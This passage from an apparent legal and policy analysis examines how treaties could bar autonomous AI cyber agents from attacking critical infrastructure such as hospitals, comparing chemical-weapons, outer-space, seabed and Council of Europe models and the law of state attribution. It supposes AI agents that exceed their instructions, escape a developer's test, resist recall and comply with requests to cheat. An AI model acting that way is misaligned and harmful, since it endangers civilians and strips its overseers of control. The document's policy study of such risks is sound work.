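The effect of an authorisation rule depends on whether an officer must approve the agent's goal, a list of targets or every action it takes. B's agency gave its model a goal, so B could truthfully say that a person had authorised the operation even if nobody chose the hospital. Requiring approval of every action would close that gap but remove most of the reason for using an agent. Requiring approval of each target seems the best compromise for a rule meant to protect hospitals, although an agent often has to pass through other people's systems to reach its target.

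Human approval must also be more than a formality. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange among members of a US-Chinese expert dialogue, Sun Chenghao warns that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems has shrunk to formal approval or symbolic oversight. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, suggests a remedy drawn from nuclear command, which is to require more than one party to agree before a force acts, but adds that leaders often resist such checks because they constrain them.

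A record would show who approved the operation, what they knew and what the agent did. Sun wants logs that classify errors and regular reports on cases where a system's decisions diverged from what its operators expected. Such records would help a government find out whether its agent had malfunctioned, which it needs to know before it can tell anyone else. They would be more useful if someone outside the unit that ran the agent could read them.

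Past operations show why recall matters. NotPetya had no built-in kill switch, and WannaCry had one that Nayak and colleagues describe as an accidental leftover from debugging. An agent inside a foreign network is hard to recall because the connection may fail when it is needed. Its designers could make it shut down unless it regularly received permission to continue, but an intelligence agency would dislike that because defenders could then stop the agent by cutting the connection.

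### The proposals of September 2026

Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, each proposed a version of such a promise in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The proposals appeared about two weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington.

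Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Sisson would give only humans the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

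Jiang proposed red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or that autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. He would add protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He has not settled the definition himself. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, he calls for more research on actual military uses to establish what such control looks like in practice.

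His other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Officials would have to respond much faster for a hotline to work in incidents that unfold at machine speed.

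Sisson's rule, as Baptista and Chen report it, applies to the start of an attack. If an officer orders an agent to bring down the other country's power grid, a human has initiated the attack, and the agent could apparently plan and carry out the rest without breaking the rule. That limit makes sense for a rule meant to stop a malfunction from starting a war, but it makes the rule narrower than a ban on autonomous cyberattacks. The rule would also protect only China and the United States, and only from each other, so state D's hospitals would gain nothing unless D was one of the two.

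In the earlier exchange with Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, suggested a stricter pledge, under which neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications, even if a human ordered it. An investigator would still have to show that the attacker had used AI, but would not have to show what its officers had approved.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed the Brookings proposals. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the two countries' September deal on AI incidents has no enforcement or verification mechanism. Jiang (2026) recalls that an earlier unofficial dialogue warned of the dangers of cyberattacks on nuclear command, but its points did not enter US-Chinese policy. According to Fudan University, Jiang has also called for consensus within the UN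 on red lines for military AI. A UN consensus would bring in states such as B and D.

### Carrying the cyber norms over to military AI

*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study published on 18 September by the UN research institute UNIDIR, draws lessons from cyber diplomacy for future discussions of military AI. It covers areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Reusing the existing cyber norms is attractive because UN members have already accepted them by consensus, and diplomats could adapt the agreed text instead of starting again.

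States could adapt the existing cyber norms to autonomous agents fairly easily. The norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure might be extended so that states are expected not to let an agent select such infrastructure as a target. A state whose agent hit a hospital could then not excuse itself by saying it never intended the attack, because its fault would lie in letting the agent choose the target. The norm on requests for help might oblige a state that has lost control of an agent to help the victim stop it.

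However, if the new norms have the same status as the old ones, they would not legally oblige states to follow them. They would only set expectations that other governments could cite in public. The UN process is also slow. UN experts proposed eleven norms in 2015, and there were still eleven when the working group finished in July 2025. The group's final report added little that was new, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI. A permanent UN mechanism now takes over the work.

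Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, accepts that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now. But he told the South China Morning Post that countries broadly agree that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons and that humans must keep control over the use of force. Much of what the red line would cover, such as a quiet intrusion in peacetime, may not count as force and so may fall outside that agreement.

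### Treating states like other deployers

Nayak and colleagues make the most far-reaching proposal. Their framework, published in October 2026, starts from European digital law, which requires large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their systems and submit to independent audits. They want similar duties for states that deploy autonomous cyber weapons, which they define as systems that select their own targets from a set and choose their own actions within limits a state has authorised, without real-time human approval of each engagement.

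States would have three duties. The first would be to have a panel, including an independent AI expert and a specialist in humanitarian law, review each autonomous cyber weapon, and to deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready. This duty builds on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which already requires parties to review new weapons for legality. The United States never ratified the protocol, so the duty would bind it only if it chose to adopt the practice.

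The second duty is a treaty clause making a state that authorises such a system responsible for harm the system causes within the terms of the authorisation, whether or not a person approved the particular target. The state could avoid responsibility only by proving both that its control over the system exceeded a set standard and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Placing the burden of proof on the state, which holds the logs, is probably the framework's most useful idea.

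However, the clause's drafting needs work because it covers only harm within the terms of the authorisation. A state might argue that the clause does not apply when an agent breaks its limits, however badly the state controlled the agent. On that reading, the new clause would be weaker than existing law, which already holds a state responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their instructions.

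The third duty is to obtain the legislature's approval before deploying a system that is permitted to attack civilian targets. Willing states could adopt all three duties without waiting for a treaty.

The second duty's standard is a score between 0 and 1 for "meaningful human control". It combines how well the state understands the system and can predict its targets, whether the state can stop the system, how much time it has to do so, and whether anyone can audit the result.

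| Dimension | Weight | WannaCry | Volt Typhoon | Hypothetical defensive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Prediction | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Weighted score | | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The pass mark is 0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R), where p is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. If p is 0.85, the pass mark is 0.875, and the hypothetical system passes. For a hospital, p is 1, so the pass mark rises to 0.98 and every system in the study fails.

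This is close to a red line around hospitals, but only because the formula is designed to require a perfect score from the reference system on everything except override when a target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues call the weights and the ratio illustrative. They also had three copies of a language model score the same cases. The copies gave the hypothetical system 0.80 to 0.82, below even the lower pass mark, so it is unclear whether any usable system could comply.

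The past cases also fit the framework poorly. Most involved conventional malware that followed fixed instructions. Volt Typhoon's operators did much of their work by hand, and the framework excludes the SolarWinds intrusion and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid for that same reason. The scores show how little control states kept over some of their older weapons, but they are weak evidence about AI agents.

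### Attacks in which no state takes part

The framework also excludes the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel network, because a criminal group carried it out. Critics can fairly object that a rule for states that deploy agents does not cover attacks by criminal groups, just as it does not cover the escaped test.

Supporters can reply that most countries already make hacking a crime, so a criminal who uses an agent breaks the law without any new red line. A rule for states would fill the gap left when governments exempt their own agencies from those laws to authorise operations abroad. This reply works well for criminals but poorly for accidents, since hacking offences generally require intent and nobody at the company meant to attack anyone. It will also become somewhat weaker as models spread, because criminals will be able to run operations that once needed a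 state. A rule for states that deploy agents thus needs a companion rule for the people who build and test models, and Jiang's own research agenda includes laws to regulate private technology companies.

### States that deny their operations

Intelligence agencies work in secret, and a government that breaks the promise will usually deny it. Nayak and colleagues do not solve this problem. Their framework assumes that someone has already traced the operation to a state, and they leave the standard of proof to later work. They would also bar claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. This is fair to the accused but would exclude some of the strongest evidence governments have.

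Denial does not always work. Governments or large security companies have publicly attributed all eleven operations in the study, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks. But the study finds that legal consequences and compensation were close to absent even in these cases, so better attribution alone would not produce them.

A promise can also influence a government from the inside. Officers need orders, and lawyers and legislators can ask whether an order complies with the state's commitments. Under an authorisation rule, they can ask specifically for the name of the person who approved the target. This effect will be small in a country where nobody can ask the security services that question.

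Foreign governments would find an authorisation rule particularly hard to check. The traffic that reaches D's hospital may look the same whether an officer in B approved the attack or the agent chose it. Kahl adds that offensive software can sit on civilian as well as military networks, and that inspections thorough enough to find it might expose a country's weaknesses or help its rivals spy. Shifting the burden of proof to B helps only once D can show that B ran the agent.

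The promise is most useful to states that fear being misunderstood. A government whose agent has malfunctioned has good reason to admit it and produce the logs, because it may otherwise face retaliation. If B meant to disable the hospital and expects to remain hidden, it has no such reason, and D must build its case without B's help.

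## The case for binding states to control the companies under their jurisdiction

A rule that bound only developers would leave state B free to attack the hospitals, and one that bound only deploying states would not cover the company in state A whose agent escapes from a test. One treaty could cover both cases if each government promised that its own agencies would not cross the line and that it would stop companies under its jurisdiction from crossing it. B would break the first promise if its agency attacked, and A, as the home state, would be bound by the second to control the company.

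The combination also gives D a government to deal with. After an escaped test, the hospital would otherwise have to sue a foreign company, probably in a foreign court. Under a treaty, D could complain to A, which is easy to find and can order the company to hand over its logs.

Chesterman (2021) argues in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that industry self-restraint will not preserve red lines and that states have to enforce them, coordinated by an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He contrasts AI with gene-splicing, where scientists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed to defer the riskiest experiments. Almost all of them worked at public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers could attend a single meeting. AI developers are scattered and compete with each other, so a similar agreement among them would be hard to monitor.

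Keeping pace with AI companies is a problem for any treaty. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. Drafters can partly address this by putting the promises in the treaty and the technical thresholds in an annex that is easier to amend.

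Governments have already combined limits on their own conduct with regulation of companies in treaties on chemical weapons, outer space, the deep seabed and, most recently, AI and human rights. Each treaty divides responsibility between states and companies differently.

### Chemical weapons: a ban on states, extended to everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 places its first obligations on states. Under Article I, each party undertakes never, under any circumstances, to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. This is a red line in the full sense because it has no exception for retaliation.

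Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to extend the ban to private persons through its criminal law. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has a checklist for legislators called *National implementing legislation*. The checklist repeats the prohibitions of Article I almost word for word but changes the subject from a state to "any natural and legal person", meaning people and companies. A government can bind itself in the same statute. Canada's implementing act, for example, binds "Her Majesty", which in Canadian law means the government.

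Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers industry because ordinary factories handle chemicals that could also be used in weapons. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the convention lists these chemicals in three schedules according to their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial usefulness. Plants that make them must report to their government and admit OPCW inspectors.

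The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a useful way to handle dual use. Article II defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, so a toxic chemical is lawful if its owner intends it for industry, medicine or protection and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A cyber treaty could allow defenders' models in the same way. Compliance would be harder to check, however, because a defender and an attacker can use identical copies of one model, whereas a stock of nerve-agent ingredients far larger than a factory needs is evidence of a forbidden purpose.

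A one-sentence cyber clause on this model might read:

> Each party shall never use an autonomous cyber agent to attack critical infrastructure, shall make it a crime for any person under its jurisdiction to do so, and shall allow international inspection of developers above the capability threshold.

If B's agency attacks the hospitals, B breaks the ban and must end the attack and make reparation to D. B also owes compliance with the ban to every other party, so they can protest too. A has not breached any obligation if it passed the criminal law and admitted the inspectors.

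The clause works less well for the escaped test. No state used the agent, and an accident would probably not count as a crime. D could complain only if A had obstructed inspections or failed to enforce its law. To cover accidents, the drafters would also have to require states to make developers contain their agents during tests.

### Outer space: the state answers for the company

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 puts a heavier burden on the home state. Under Article VI, each party bears international responsibility for its "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The "appropriate" state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. The article was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in. It allowed companies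 to operate in space but required a state to take responsibility for them. The treaty also restricts what states themselves may do, for example by banning nuclear weapons in orbit under Article IV.

On the usual reading of Article VI, a company's breach counts as its state's breach, however well the state supervised it. Some lawyers read the article more narrowly, as a duty to supervise properly. A cyber clause would need to choose between them. On the usual reading, it might say:

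> Each party shall be responsible for any attack that an autonomous cyber agent run by its agencies or companies makes on another party's critical infrastructure. Each party shall also authorise and continuously supervise the companies that build such agents.

B would be responsible for its agency's attack on the hospitals. A would be responsible for the escaped test as if one of its ministries had run it. D would have to prove that the agent came from the company and that the company was under A's jurisdiction, but would not need to prove that A was at fault in supervising it.

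Deciding which state a company belongs to could be difficult. A developer may have its headquarters in one country, train its models in another and test them in a third, and the treaty's word "appropriate" does not specify which of them should supervise it. Article VII, on damage from space objects, avoids this difficulty by making several states liable at once, including any whose territory or facility was used for the launch. If the drafters copied that rule, C might have to pay because the attack was launched from servers on its territory. That seems harsh, because a rocket launch is rare and conspicuous, and a government can license each one, whereas a company that rents out servers may know nothing about what its customers run on them.

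A later convention, from 1972, makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states could create a similar regime for AI agents but expects this to be slow. States also have little experience with the existing regime. The best-known claim followed the crash of a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, but it owned the satellite, so the case shows little about whether a state would pay for damage caused by a private company.

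### The deep seabed: a duty of effort and a gap

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets companies mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors them and they sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which manages the area for all countries. Article 139 makes states responsible for ensuring that mining complies with the rules, whether they do the mining themselves or sponsor a company. Under Annex III, Article 4(4), a sponsoring state is not liable for a company's failures if the state has adopted laws and taken administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

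In 2010, Nauru, a small Pacific state sponsoring a mining company, wanted to know how much a sponsor might have to pay. The International Seabed Authority put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The eleven judges answered unanimously in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

The judges held that a duty to "ensure" compliance is a duty of due diligence. The sponsor must do its utmost, but does not guarantee that the company will obey. The effort required may change with scientific knowledge, and is greater for riskier activities. The sponsor must also act when the evidence of danger is incomplete but plausible. For AI, this would mean that a home state had to revisit its testing rules as models became better at hacking.

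A private agreement between a government and a company is not enough either. The judges objected that outsiders might never see such a contract and could not invoke it against the state. On that reasoning, a home state could not rely on informal arrangements such as OpenAI's limiting the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. The state would need public laws and officials to enforce them.

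Sponsors also have some duties that the judges called direct obligations. They must ensure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in their courts, and they have duties concerning environmental impact assessments. A sponsor that breaches one of these obligations cannot use the excuse in Annex III. A cyber treaty could treat testing before release as equivalent to an impact assessment and require A to let D's hospital sue the company.

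ITLOS held that a sponsoring state is liable for damage by a company only if the state failed in its own duty and that failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove the causal link. The judges also rejected strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

These conditions can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose the escaped agent does $200 million of damage in D and the company goes bankrupt after paying $50 million. If A supervised the company diligently, A owes nothing, and the victims bear the remaining $150 million. The same is true if A was negligent but its negligence cannot be shown to have caused the damage, for instance because a proper inspection would also have missed the fault. Some governments argued that the sponsoring state should cover the remainder. The judges found no basis for this in the convention or in general international law, and suggested that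 the Authority consider setting up a trust fund for such losses.

A clause on this model might read:

> Each party shall take all necessary and appropriate measures to ensure that neither its agencies nor its developers attack another party's critical infrastructure with autonomous cyber agents, and shall pay for damage caused by its failure to do so.

B could hardly claim to have taken all necessary measures against an attack that its own agency carried out. After the escaped test, the company would be primarily liable, and A would be liable only for damage that its own lapse caused. D would have trouble proving that lapse because the best evidence would be in the files of A's regulator. The drafters could help by requiring A to produce those files.

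### The Council of Europe: each party chooses

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened for signature a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom signed it on the first day, according to Law360's *What New Int'l Treaty Means For Global AI Regulation*.

Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks that other companies create, but it may choose whether to apply the convention's rules to them or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare its choice.

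The same article contains broad exemptions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A cyber clause on this pattern might read:

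> Each party shall prohibit autonomous cyberattacks by its public authorities and address the risk of such attacks by private developers through measures of its choice. A party need not apply this clause to national security or defence.

B would call its operation a national security matter, and the clause would not apply. D would then have to rely on existing law, which may well prohibit the attack anyway. If the drafters also copied the research exemption, A could argue that it covered the company's test. D could reply that testing a hacking agent obviously endangers other people's rights. Even if D won that argument, it would struggle to show that A's measures breached the clause, since the clause let A choose them.

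### What each state would owe

The table compares only what the draft clauses would add to existing law.

| Model | State B's agency attacks the hospitals | The company's test escapes | The company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | B owes D an end to the attack and reparation. A owes D nothing if it legislated and admitted inspectors. | A owes D reparation only if it failed to legislate, enforce or admit inspectors. | The victims bear the loss unless A was at fault. |
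| Outer space | B owes D reparation. A owes D nothing, because its company was not running the agent. | A owes D reparation even if it supervised the company well. | A pays. |
| Deep seabed | B owes D reparation. A owes D only for damage that its own lapse caused. | The company owes the victims compensation. A owes D only for damage that its own lapse caused. | The victims bear the loss unless A's lapse caused it or a fund pays. |
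| Council of Europe | B owes D nothing under the clause if it invokes national security. | A owes D only the measures it chose. | The victims bear the loss. |

The space model is the best for D and the hardest for A to accept. A would in effect insure every AI company on its territory against accidents abroad, and a single accident could cost billions of dollars. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. A government facing that liability would supervise its companies closely or refuse to sign, and the countries with the most advanced companies would have the most reason to refuse.

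The seabed model costs A less, and developers could pay for the fund that closes its gap. The best compromise would probably be a treaty that combines the chemical ban on states with the seabed model's duty to supervise companies and includes such a fund. It would cover both versions of the attack without making a careful government pay for every mistake by a company.

### Softer arrangements

States could also begin with a nonbinding document. One example is the Montreux Document of 2008, a joint initiative of Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross that covers private military and security companies. Chatham House describes it as affirming the obligations that states already have under international law. It also lists good practices, and it sorts both the obligations and the practices by whether a state hires the company (the contracting state), is where the company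 works (the territorial state), or is where the company is based (the home state).

Those roles fit the hospital case quite well. A is the home state, and B would be a contracting state if it hired a firm to run the agent. D, where the damage occurs, might count as the territorial state, and so might C, where the servers are. A cyber version could specify what each state should do without first settling who pays. But it would add little in the escaped-test case, where no government had hired anyone.

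The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024, addresses the market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. Its voluntary 2025 code of practice covers how states buy and use these tools and how they regulate the sellers. The code comes closer to the combined promise than the Montreux Document does, because many governments are customers in this market. It suits a firm that sells B a ready-made hacking agent better than it suits the developer of a general-purpose model. That developer may not think of itself as selling hacking tools, and B's agency may have bought access under a false name.

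Chatham House finds that states and companies have adopted and enforced such initiatives unevenly, but that the initiatives create reputational pressure and give other legal measures something to build on. A UN working group has drafted a convention on private military companies that extends to services in cyberspace, but Chatham House thinks a binding instrument is still some way off and doubts that Russia would join. A soft document is therefore best seen as a way to agree on the wording of a treaty. D could cite it against B but could not claim compensation under it.

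Lawyers can also do some of this work without waiting for diplomats. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a Yale professor and the US State Department's former legal adviser, and his Yale colleague Beatrice Walton ask international lawyers to treat technology executives' warnings about AI as grounds for urgent legal efforts to regulate it.

Koh already has a method for this, the Oxford Process, which he and other experts formed during the COVID-19 pandemic. It issued statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, including those against health care, elections and infrastructure, and more than 100 specialists signed each one. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh said that official groups working on such norms had stalemated, so the experts decided to work on them "in a grassroots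 way". The group plans to address AI as well.

A statement like this could help D argue that B's attack was unlawful and set out what a careful home state should do about its AI companies. An inspectorate or a compensation fund would need the consent of governments, so the statement could not create either.

### Building the promise into the agent

The main proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* is technical as well as legal. States would agree on a treaty and then deploy only agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach it. Such an agent might work through these steps before it acted:

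1. It looks for possible breaches of the treaty in its goal and in the steps it plans to take.
2. It finds the relevant provision and compares plausible interpretations of it.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other law or the rulings of a body that the treaty designates.
4. It estimates the likelihood of a breach and refuses to act if this exceeds the risk that the treaty allows.

For the hospital attack, this would close the gap left when an officer approves an agent's goal but not each target. The agent would check its intermediate steps as well as the goal, and would have to stop or find another route if a step would disable a hospital.

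The paper's case also rests on a comparison with human officers. An officer may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press, or worry about prosecution and foreign sanctions. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and has no other constraints provides none of these checks. The paper calls such agents "henchmen" and cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Governments that replace officers with AI agents would lose one of the usual reasons states keep their promises, unless they built a substitute into the software.

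A treaty-following agent would need to interpret the law competently. In 2025, AI-written legal arguments entered anonymously in the Jessup competition, a leading mock trial in international law, received average to superior scores. Knowing why an agent reached its conclusion is harder. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law and then fail to use it. An agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave. The paper suggests that governments could stress-test each other's agents until they were satisfied with the decisions, even if they could not verify the reasoning.

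Verification remains the main difficulty. D could test one of B's agents and still not know whether B later used a different one, or whether another department in B had an agent without the constraint. An attack on a protected hospital also would not prove that an AI agent was involved. The proposal, like a rule on human authorisation, therefore works best for a government that wants to keep its promise.

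It also leaves out private companies, since the paper covers only agents that states deploy. A home state could require its developers to build the same constraint into their products, but that might not prevent the escaped test, because a company may have to run a model without the constraint to find out how well the model can hack.

### Regulator, customer and rival

The combined view relies on A to control a company that A may need. A's intelligence agencies may buy the company's models, and A may see the company's lead as a national advantage. Strict regulation would deprive A's government of a tool and let foreign competitors catch up. The export-control order of June 2026 illustrates the conflict, since the US government first restored the one of the two models with weaker safeguards.

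The chemical convention largely avoids this conflict because its parties have given up chemical weapons, so a government loses nothing militarily when it polices its chemical industry. Few governments would give up cyber agents so completely, since they want them for defence and spying. If a treaty banned only certain attacks, home states would still be customers for the models they were supposed to restrain.

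Outside checks can reduce the risk that a home state supervises its own companies too loosely. International inspectors do not work for the home state, though it may resist them for fear of spying. Under the seabed regime, the International Seabed Authority supervises companies alongside the sponsoring state, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear a claim that a sponsor has acted unreasonably. The space model relies on the home state's self-interest instead. If the state must pay for a company's accidents, its finance ministry has a reason to want strict supervision even if its intelligence agencies do not.

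The objection is a good reason not to trust a home state to judge its own performance, but a weaker reason to leave the home state out, because only A can give D and the inspectors the power to enter the company's offices or stop a release.

### Non-parties as havens

If state E stays outside the treaty, a developer could move there. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that someone in Nairobi can use a model trained in Silicon Valley within seconds, so a company that moved could keep its foreign customers. The seabed judges also feared that companies would seek out sponsoring states "of convenience" with lighter rules, so they held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard of responsibility. A common standard prevents havens among the parties to a treaty, but it would not apply to E.

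The Chemical Weapons Convention has provisions for dealing with states that have not joined it. The OPCW checklist includes a ban on making the most dangerous listed chemicals outside the territories of the parties, or sending them there. A cyber treaty could likewise forbid developers to train models that exceed the capability threshold in a non-party state, or to transfer such models' parameters to anyone there.

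Parties to the chemical convention must also apply their criminal law to their own nationals abroad. The requirement, quoted in a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief, covers "natural persons" but not companies. Under a similar rule, A could prosecute its citizens who went to work on a banned model in E, but not a new company they registered there. The drafters could partly close that gap by including companies that A's nationals control, as Article 139 of the seabed regime does.

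The parties could also use markets and hardware as leverage. They could ban sales of E's models in their countries, which would matter to a company that needed those customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and track the specialised chips they require. The paper concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for this. A narrower cyber treaty would require less of governments, but the countries where most frontier developers are based would still need to join.

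These tools work better on companies than on governments because companies need customers, staff and chips. If B doesn't join the treaty, A can forbid its own developers to supply B, but B's agency may still steal a model or download an open-weight one. B would not have broken the treaty, so D would have to rely on existing law.

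## Whose act it is when an AI agent attacks

A rule for states that deploy AI agents is useful only if an injured state can show that an attack was a state's act. When an autonomous cyber agent disables the hospitals in state D, D must connect the agent's conduct to the people who ran it, and those people to the government of state B. Most scholarly argument about AI concerns the agent, but in the best-known AI espionage case so far, the hard part is proving the link between the people and the government.

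The International Law Commission's articles of 2001 govern both connections. The commission cannot legislate, but *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) finds that courts, governments and scholars treat its articles on attribution as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The paper also distinguishes legal attribution from political attribution, in which one government publicly blames another. The accuser may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make a wrongdoer stop, only if the law attributes a wrongful act to the accused state.

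### The articles that matter

| Article | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The conduct of a state organ, meaning any official or body within the state's structure, whatever its function or rank | An officer in B's cyber command sends the agent into the hospitals. |
| 5 | The conduct of a person or company that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while exercising it | B's law gives a security firm the job of disabling foreign networks, and the firm runs the agent. |
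| 7 | Official conduct under Article 4 or 5 that exceeds the person's authority or breaks orders | The officer had permission only to spy, but disables the hospitals anyway. |
| 8 | The conduct of private persons who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | B's agency tells a criminal gang to attack the hospitals. |
| 11 | Private conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A gang attacks the hospitals for its own reasons, and B's president then declares the attack an operation of the state. |
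| 16 | Help that one state knowingly gives another state to commit a wrongful act | A's government supplies the model to B, knowing what B plans to do with it. |

Article 4 is the easiest for D to use. D does not have to show that anyone senior approved the attack, because a junior officer's conduct is also the conduct of the state. A body can count as an organ even if domestic law does not give it that status, provided it depends completely on the state and has no freedom of its own. Article 7 prevents the government from denying responsibility for an officer who exceeded their authority. The state is not responsible for purely private conduct, such as an officer breaking into a bank for personal gain.

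Article 7 does not cover groups whose conduct is attributed to a state under Article 8. If B's agency instructs a gang to copy the hospitals' records and the gang shuts the hospitals down instead, B can argue that the shutdown went beyond its instructions and was the gang's own act. B could not argue this if its own officers had shut the hospitals down, or if it had given the gang public powers by law. A government that wants to avoid responsibility therefore has a reason to use informal proxies.

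Article 11 requires a clear statement from the highest level of government, and praise for the hackers is not enough. Chen and colleagues mention a suggestion that a state might also adopt an operation by using its own cyber forces to protect it from people trying to stop it. Governments rarely claim secret operations, so Article 11 will seldom help D.

Article 16 differs from the others because it does not turn one party's conduct into another's. It makes the helping state responsible for its own help. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, sets out three conditions:

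1. The helping state knows the circumstances that make the other state's conduct wrongful.
2. It gives the help in order to facilitate the wrongful act, and the help does facilitate it.
3. The act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it.

In the hospital case, A's government would not meet these conditions merely because a company in A sold the model to B, but it might if its officials approved the sale after learning of the planned attack. Zigane argues that American military aid to Israel appears to satisfy all three conditions, and infers American knowledge partly from published UN reports. If a court accepted that kind of inference, A could not safely ignore public reports about how B used its agents. But D would still have to show that A meant to facilitate the attack, which is hard when A can say it supplied a general-purpose model for defence.

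### Effective control and overall control

The words "instructions", "direction" and "control" in Article 8 describe different relationships. A state gives instructions when it orders or asks a group to do something. It directs a group when it leads the group over time without spelling out each task. The meaning of control is the most disputed, because two international courts have defined it differently.

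The International Court of Justice set the stricter test, effective control, in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even this much support did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

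The court applied the same test in 2007 in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had paid and supplied those forces, but the court found no proof that Serbia had instructed, directed or effectively controlled the massacre, so the killings were not Serbia's acts. The court did hold Serbia responsible for breaching its separate duty to prevent genocide.

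Between those judgments, the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, overall control, in its 1999 appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it supports the group, for instance with money, training or equipment, and also helps to organise or plan its military activity. It need not control each operation. The tribunal needed the test to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. In 2007 the International Court of Justice accepted that the test might suit that purpose but rejected it for state responsibility, because it would make states answer for too much.

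The choice of test could decide the hospital case. Suppose B pays a hacking group, gives it an AI agent and helps plan a campaign against D's public services, but the group picks the hospitals itself. D would probably fail to attribute the attack to B under the effective control test, but would have a good chance under the overall control test.

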